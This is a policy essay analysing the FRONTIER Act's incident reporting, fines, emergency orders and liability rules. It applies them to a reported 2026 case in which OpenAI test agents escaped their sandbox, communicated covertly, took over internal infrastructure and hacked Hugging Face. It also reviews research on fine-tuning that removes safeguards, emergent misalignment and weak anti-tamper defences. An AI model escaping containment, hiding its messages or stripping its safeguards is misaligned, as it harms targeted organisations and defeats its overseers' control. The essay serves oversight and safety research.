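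The bill counts the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. It makes no such exception for loss of control, and requires no minimum amount of harm.

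### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems after escaping from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. It also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had run the tests without those guardrails to measure the models' full abilities. Someone testing the public service would therefore have been testing a different model with stronger protections.

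Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force, OpenAI had been classed as a very large developer, and the Act had covered both models. How soon the government heard about the problem would have depended on how soon OpenAI had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that it had lost control.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI had found | Incident report due, if that was enough |
|---|---|---|
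| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a makeshift message board and getting onto the internet without permission | About 29 May |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the hacking tests and decided not to stop them | 30 June |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and took it offline | 8 July |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack | 23 July |

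Under the earliest reading, the government would have had about six weeks' warning before the attack. Under the latest, it would have received a report two days after OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and the report would have added very little.

The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent looking something up online is a minor fault in a test. That argument is much weaker for the events of 5 July, when an agent had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and staff had already traced suspicious activity there to the hacking tests. A report should have reached the government within 72 hours, by 8 July, which was three days before the main attack began. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before that deadline, and the bill would not have required it to wait for a reply.

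It is also unclear whose knowledge would count. The people who saw the warning signs in May worked on one internal team. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. If the developer "learns" a fact only when senior staff understand it, a badly organised company gets more time to report than a well-organised one.

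The other deadlines would have helped less. If OpenAI's IVO had filed a regular report on 1 April, its next might not have been due until 1 October. If the IVO had learned of the problem on 5 July and decided that day that its earlier finding no longer held, its supplemental report could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A quarterly summary of internal risks, if due at the end of June, could have mentioned what happened in May. But OpenAI would have written that summary itself, just after its on-call staff had decided that the tests could continue.

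An early report might still have helped to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but did not name its source. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests. An official who already had a report that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a hacking test could have asked on 16 July whether those agents were responsible, four days before OpenAI found the link.

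The public would not have learned any sooner, because incident reports under the bill are confidential. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress and the President would contain only anonymised totals and similar information. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to its text on Counsel Stack.

OpenAI did not have to report the breach to California. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing in August that this one "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The FRONTIER Act's definition is better here, because a company can lose control of a dangerous model during a test without anyone getting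 hurt. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the breach. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. An IVO under the bill would have a legal right to the relevant records and could ask who knew what in May.

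Voluntary disclosure may leave out a lot more. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

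The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that account is right, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but responded too slowly, and a 72-hour reporting rule would not have sped up the response.

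## What can a regulator do when a model fails?

A developer can fail an outcome-based standard in two ways. It can break a procedural duty, for instance by refusing to hire an assessor, withholding records or missing a reporting deadline. Or it can meet every procedural duty and still run a model whose risk is too high. Procedural failures are usually easier to prove, but the standard exists to prevent excessive risk.

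The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, fines very large developers for procedural failures but contains no fine for excessive risk. Its only direct remedy for excessive risk is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

### What the FRONTIER Act fines

A very large developer that violates any of the subsections listed in Section 5(p) can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation.

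| Subsection | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| (b) | Retain a licensed IVO |
| (e) | Give the IVO access to records, staff and systems |
| (g) | Respond to the IVO's report and send the government a follow-up report |
| (h) | Obtain an extra assessment if the Under Secretary orders one |
| (i) | Respond to the IVO's supplemental reports |
| (j) | Publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment |
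| (k) | Nothing express; it lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports |

The penalty also covers a material misstatement or omission in the developer's follow-up report. Nothing on the list requires the developer to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The closest is subsection (g), which requires the developer to describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take" to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A court might reject "none" as an answer, but promising a weak fix would probably satisfy the text.

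Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that skilled testers can get past a model's virology safeguards in a day, and that the model's benefits do not justify the remaining risk. By 15 March, the developer replies that it will study the problem. By 22 March, the IVO issues an opinion that the reply is inadequate. By 31 March, the developer has sent that opinion to the government and published a redacted copy of the assessment. The developer has met every deadline and owes nothing, though the model is as dangerous as it was on 1 March. If it had ignored the IVO's report, it could owe up to $1 million a day from mid-March.

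The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the model had been fixed, but if it had not, the result would be a second bad report. An IVO that had wrongly approved the same model could lose its licence for missing the outcome, but the bill sets no corresponding fine for the developer.

Other parts of the bill could narrow this gap. Section 4 fines a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a company that had promised to withdraw any model with such weak safeguards would be liable if it kept the model running. The Under Secretary could also make this promise a minimum requirement for every framework. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the bill says frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But section 4 lists what a framework must contain without mentioning the Under Secretary's regulations, so a developer could contest a fine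 that rested on them alone.

Two other provisions look less useful. The Attorney General can seek an injunction to enforce section 5, but that section contains no duty to achieve the outcome, so a judge could not enforce one. The rules on licensing IVOs must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". The phrase appears next to "loss of license", so it probably refers to an IVO's own shortcomings. Even if it applied to developers, section 5(p) sets no fine for breaking a regulation.

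The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is more open to argument. It means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which, read literally, covers a present risk of a catastrophe that is not near. A model that already carried a material risk of helping someone make a weapon might qualify even if nobody was known to be trying. On that reading, Commerce could act against most models that failed the outcome standard. It could also act against some that passed, because the emergency test does not weigh a model's benefits. However, under the bill, IVOs are to refer a failing model to Commerce only when the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some failures do not. A court would probably give "imminent" some effect and ask for evidence that the danger was close.

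### Earlier powers or restraint

Even some of the bill's supporters, including Fathom, worry about the gap. Fathom wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream".

One such tool would be a corrective order, which would require a developer to fix a specific flaw by a date the Under Secretary sets or pay a fine. The European Commission already has similar powers under the AI Act. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concern about a risk, it can request that the developer reduce that risk (Article 93) and fine a developer that does not comply (Article 101). ARI's plan would go further. The government would penalise developers who miss federal minimum standards, and any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate would halt development or deployment until it was resolved.

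The argument for limiting regulators' powers is that officials may use broad powers badly. King sees it as a strength that Commerce would intervene only when catastrophic risk is imminent, and that companies would stay free to adapt within their own frameworks. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte likewise presents the bill as oversight that keeps pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

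This argument is stronger for AI than for most industries because the outcome is hard to measure. If two competent assessors can disagree about whether a model's risk is acceptable, an official who could fine developers for unacceptable risk would have a lot of discretion, and could use it against companies that are out of political favour. Fines might also make assessments less honest. A bad report currently causes a developer some embarrassment. If it led to a fine of $1 million a day, the developer would have more reason to hide doubtful results and look for a lenient IVO.

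Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution most when honest audits exposed them to real penalties, and a developer that can ignore its IVO without penalty has little reason to make an expensive fix. A corrective order would answer most of the objections to fining developers directly for excessive risk, because the developer would know exactly what it had to do and could contest the order before it owed anything. The main weakness is that officials would have to know which fix to order.

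Congress will probably have to take up this question again next year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in binding frameworks for frontier models and mandatory kill switches, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### How an emergency order works

An emergency order under section 8 can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The process starts when the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

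The Secretary must then notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill does not set a length for this stage. If the danger is too immediate to allow this stage, the Secretary can skip it, explain why in writing and offer the developer a chance to fix the problem soon after the order takes effect.

Commerce can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as it is served. The Secretary does not yet need a technical assessment. The order can cover the whole model or only a narrow use, such as answering biology questions from customers whose identity the company has not checked. It must state the conditions for lifting it. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and normally covers models made from the one it names.

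Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 June and the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 June | Last day for the developer to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 11 July | Last day for Commerce to hold the hearing and decide |
| 15 July | Last day to issue a final order, because the provisional order lapses on 16 July |
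| 13 October | A final order issued on 15 July lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, Commerce must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order decides whether it was justified.

Commerce also has deadlines to meet. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after deciding any hearing the developer requested in time. If Commerce were still deliberating on 16 July, the restrictions would end, and the Secretary could not impose them again through another provisional order unless the facts were materially different.

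A final order requires a written finding that explains the evidence. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the finding must include an assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding on the current facts. The developer can apply at any point to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

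Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until Commerce has issued a final one. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must expedite the case. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can set it aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, the judge considers whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis for the decision and does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

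A company could therefore lose its main product for about six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. Under ARI's alternative, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would protect companies better from a mistaken or politically motivated order. But officials would have to prepare a technical case in three days, and it may take longer than that just to find out what a model has done.

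The bill does less to keep Commerce from making the opposite mistake, failing to act. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary has no deadline to respond and may decide to do nothing. No other federal official could restrict the model on the same ground, because section 8 would be the exclusive route even for the President. That matters because President Trump, according to AP, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. But ARI claims that his administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the exclusivity clause would force officials who cited an imminent catastrophe to give reasons and meet deadlines.

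### What the penalties amount to

Consider a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, or about $110 million a day. The table gives the highest penalties it could face.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Cost to this developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, procedural breach or breach of its own framework | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year (0.9% of revenue) |
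| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $3.65 billion for one violation lasting a year (9.1%) |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1.2 billion (3%) |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation (0.0025%) |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for a repeat violation (0.0075%) |

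The developer takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes, so a single fine under SB 53 would hurt it mainly through bad publicity. The company could treat even the FRONTIER Act's daily fine as a business expense. If a new model earned a profit of $10 million a day and the company had to choose between withdrawing it and breaking a promise in its framework, it could pay the maximum fine and keep 90% of the profit. The Attorney General could stop this with an injunction, since defying a court carries much more serious consequences.

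The same flat fine could destroy a smaller company. A developer counts as large once its revenue passes $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. For a developer just above that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation that lasted a year would be more than 20 times its annual revenue, although a court could impose less. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, adjusts better to a company's size, but it would barely penalize a research company that spends billions and sells nothing. That is presumably why the EU also has a fixed amount.

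The FRONTIER Act could cost a big company more than the EU's maximum fine only if the company breaks an emergency order. At $10 million a day, the fine for a single violation passes $1.2 billion after 120 days. People who wilfully break an order, or direct others to, also face up to ten years in prison. The prison term is likely to deter executives more than the fine, which they can pass on to shareholders.

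Neither the Under Secretary nor an IVO could impose the civil penalties. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, would have to sue. A state could therefore sue if the federal government was reluctant to, but only over breaches of procedural duties or frameworks, because emergency orders are reserved for Commerce and the US Attorney General. If the federal government later sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

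Regulators have barely begun to use their existing powers. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. California's attorney general brought the most prominent US case, against OpenAI, in November, and no court has ruled on it.

### Why a failure is hard to prove

The government could prove from the dates that a developer missed a deadline, but to prove that a model's risk was too high, it would have to persuade a court to accept an estimate. In the earlier example, a model with $10 billion in benefits and a possible trillion-dollar catastrophe breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100. If experts can only narrow that probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $50 billion. As with the laboratory trial, the result then depends on who has the burden of proof.

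In a lawsuit over a fine, the government would normally carry the burden of proof. This may be a good reason for the bill to tie fines to procedural duties. It is also a reason to turn the outcome into narrower requirements, such as a minimum time that skilled attackers need to defeat the safeguards. The government would have a fair chance of proving that a developer had breached that requirement, though a developer could meet it and still run a dangerous model.

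A developer could cite every year without an incident as evidence that its model is safe, even though a clean record proves as little about a model as it does about an IVO. Commerce would have a similar problem after an emergency order that worked, because nobody could show that the catastrophe would have happened without it. Officials who expect to be criticized for such an order may wait for clearer evidence than the situation allows.

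After a catastrophe, the harm would be obvious, but its cause might be unclear. An attacker might have used several AI models, scientific papers and advice from other people. Investigators would have to work out what each contributed, and might find no record of what the attacker asked a downloaded model.

### Liability and insurance

Victims can also sue. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity, and it preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include negligence law. Victims can sue even if Commerce is unwilling to act, and the possible damages are far larger than the fines. The risk of paying damages gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

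Lawsuits could also fill part of the gap in section 5(p), though only after people have been hurt. A developer that ignores an IVO's warning owes no fine for the risk itself, but the warning leaves a written record that the developer knew about the danger. The bill does not expressly keep IVO reports out of court, and a lawyer for the victims would probably make that record the centre of the case.

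A favourable audit can help the developer instead. Under the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, an audit that followed a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the victims' claim. Suppose an auditor approves a company's safeguards in January, the company loosens a filter in March and an attacker exploits the change in June. The company can show the jury its January audit, and the victims can reply that the audit covered a different system. If the audit were conclusive, the company would win before anyone examined the March change. The bill also doesn't make a company liable solely for failing to meet one of the bill's standards, so victims still have to prove their case in the usual way.

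The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from almost all of these suits, leaving the developer as the main target. ARI would allow an IVO some protection while government examiners covered the same ground, but would remove it as private examinations became the main check. That seems sensible, because a careless IVO does more damage when nobody else is checking.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. Spending $300 million to remove the risk would therefore be well worth it for the public but not for the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and larger damages awards do not solve it.

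Insurance can help with losses that are large but still payable. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's mistakes has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. Requiring developers to carry insurance would also guarantee victims some money if a developer went bankrupt, but the FRONTIER Act does not require it.

An insurer would face the same lack of evidence as a regulator. The expected payout on a $1 billion policy is $100,000 a year if the annual chance of a full claim is 1 in 10,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 100. An insurer that could not tell which was right might charge far too much or refuse to sell the policy. Insurers also prefer risks that are independent of each other, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. A $1 billion policy would also cover only a thousandth of a trillion-dollar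 loss.

The US nuclear industry deals with a similar problem by combining private insurance with a shared pool, to which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident. The law also caps the industry's total liability. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial interest in each other's safety and a reason to support strict assessments of their rivals. But there are few frontier developers, so the pool would be small, and if liability were capped, the public would still bear any losses above the cap.

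## Does a passing result survive fine-tuning and other changes?

Regulators, courts and insurers would rely on test results, but a result covers only the weights, filters, tools and instructions that the testers used. A company that buys or downloads the model will often want to change at least one of these. A hospital may fine-tune it on clinical notes, and a phone maker may shrink it to fit on a handset. Neither intends any harm, but the developer's result doesn't cover the modified system.

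Whether a passing result still holds after the model is changed depends on the evidence behind it. The developer may have shown that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it refuses to use an ability it has, or that filters catch what the model fails to refuse.

### What each change can undo

Developers usually teach refusals late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that this training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. If so, a low rate of harmful answers shows that the suppression works but gives little evidence about which abilities remain. Filters are even easier to lose, because they are not part of the weights that people download.

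Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 99% of the harmful answers the model does give. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. If a customer fine-tunes the model until it refuses only 10% of such requests, about 1 in 110 succeeds with the filter still on, and 9 in 10 succeed without it.

| Change | What someone does | What it can void |
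|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Trains the model to comply, or teaches it a dangerous specialty | Refusal results; with enough specialist data, a finding that the model lacks an ability |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Trains the model for an ordinary task | Refusal results, usually in part |
| Compression | Stores the weights less precisely or deletes some of them | Refusal results |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Refusal results, and possibly findings about ability |
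| Distillation | Trains a new model on the old one's outputs | Everything, since nobody has tested the new model |
| Added tools | Gives the model a search engine or a command line | Findings that the model lacks knowledge or cannot act on it |
| Removed filters | Runs the weights alone | Any result that counted on the filters |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which compression, merging and distillation each made models less safe. But most experiments have tested fine-tuning, and researchers have not yet tried the other changes on models hardened against tampering, so the evidence for the table's rows on those three changes is thinner.

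### How little training it took in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that were widely used at the time. They could change OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only by uploading examples to OpenAI's hosted service, but they could download the weights of the other model, a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions that the companies' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

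| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that rewarded obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

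Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's service. The last two rows matter more for an honest business. A company that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca to make it more useful would have produced a model that gave the worst kind of answer nearly six times as often, and it would not have known unless it repeated the safety tests. The starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each dataset, so the system prompt also affected the result.

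Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI heard about the findings before publication and may have tightened its service, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. They do show that a safety result can fail after a change nobody intended to be dangerous.

### Newer models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TamperBench*. They tampered with 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each in nine ways, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and direct interference with the model's internal signals. For each pairing of model and method, they searched dozens of settings for the most damaging one, as a determined attacker would. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

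They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. This condition is sensible because a model can lose its competence along with its refusals, and such a model would agree to help with a weapon but would probably be bad at it. When they dropped the condition, one Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) became very compliant, but its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

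Even with the condition in place, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that researchers had hardened. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but less than the malicious methods did.

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of a frontier model. In smaller trials on two larger models, harmful fine-tuning took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, which gives no sign that size protects a model. These results don't cover the largest open models of late 2026, but anyone claiming that those models' refusals are more durable would need evidence. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

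### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The damage described so far is a loss of refusals, which a tester could find by repeating the original refusal tests. In 2025, however, Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about things unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It occurred about 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

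In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the degradation that any fine-tuning causes. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, including one about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. For that opening, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

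GPT-4o became clearly worse again, with misaligned answers up by 13 percentage points on this test and 23 points on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open-weight models, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the effect in both of two training runs. Three more showed it in one. Most small models seem to be safe from this particular problem, but that offers little reassurance about the larger models a frontier AI law would cover.

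Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies during training and found that the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. The two studies used different set-ups, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a regulator could not yet rely on careful training to prevent misalignment.

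Early stopping also works only if the company checks for misbehaviour during training. A software firm that fine-tunes a model on its own code will test whether the model writes better code, but has no obvious reason to ask it about betrayal. Zhang and colleagues find that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, so a short safety check might include only questions the model still answers well.

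A good score before fine-tuning also doesn't predict a good score after it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models that were best aligned at the start tended to deteriorate most, although the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could try to make them harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates attacks on its own model and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Researchers measure the strength of a defence by how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it withstands, where one step is a single update of the weights after a small batch of examples.

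The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues say that when other teams attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues added a defence called Booster to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then attacked it with brief fine-tuning in which 2% of the examples were harmful. The defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but under a full-strength attack the score was at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully report the 0.07 to an assessor, even though the defence would fail against anyone prepared to train for longer.

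None of the seven defences tested withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. One, TAR, lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of three models and had no effect on the other two. The version released by TAR's developers did somewhat better against the worst attack, but it scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model, a loss few companies would accept in a product.

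New defences continue to appear. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing defences collapsed after five passes through a customer's training data, while its own method held for 50. The 50-pass figure comes from the method's inventors, and such figures have often proved unreliable in this field.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents that mentioned terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training, and the filtered models did just as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

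They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning also had no effect on the result, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

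In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still not much. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make and cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Someone who already had dangerous documents, or the expertise to write them, would face a much lower barrier.

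A model that lacks knowledge can also look it up. The filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence the team tried. A test result showing that a model lacks certain knowledge could therefore stop being valid once someone connects the model to a search engine. This may add less risk than it seems to, because a person with the same search engine could read the passages directly, but a model could still help a novice find and understand them.

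Later work also supports filtering training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The benefit grew with model size, and they report that filtering was ten times as robust to harmful fine-tuning as a leading method for making a trained model forget. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and neither they nor O'Brien's team tested a model capable of giving serious help with a weapon.

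OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several other biology datasets by about half, yet the model did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without the same cuts. This shows that an assessor should measure what a model knows and not accept a developer's statement that it filtered the data as evidence. It does not refute the Deep Ignorance result, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it.

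| Safeguard | Further training it withstood | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals (Llama 2, 2023) | Very little: 5 steps made half the answers harmful | Outside researchers |
| Tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps at best | Outside researchers |
| Removing documents before training | 10,000 steps, unless the model also gets the documents | The method's developers |

Casper and colleagues add that filtering training data seems to work for broad fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They also say it may be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot be applied to a model that already exists.

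### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can't stop people from changing a published model, but it can make the harmful changes itself before release and test the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI with the larger version of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

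They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist datasets. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

The biology results show why a test of the released version is not enough. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the harmful fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts on those questions, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it was roughly level with or below o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be under its "High" threshold, the point at which a model would give novices meaningful help in making a known biological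 threat. The fine-tuned model's hacking skill barely improved, and it failed every exercise in simulated networks unless it got hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) frames the release decision as two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the tests.

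This was a serious exercise because Wallace and colleagues had access to OpenAI's best training methods, which most attackers lack. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests before release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their datasets were fairly small, that they used simple tools, and that they did not try putting back the biology documents that had been filtered out.

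A worst-case test can support the claim that fine-tuning on a given budget, with the methods and data available at the time, does not make the model more dangerous than a stated level. That claim may not hold later, even though the released weights stay the same, because fine-tuning methods improve, computing gets cheaper, and stronger models can write better training data. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on the test, and the cost of equivalent training halves every year. Three years later, an attacker could match the test for $125,000, and one with $1 million could go well beyond it.

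The comparison with other open models can also hide a gradual rise in risk, as the comparison in the Beam trial could, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. They think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A worst-case test would then show only that the developer should not publish the model.

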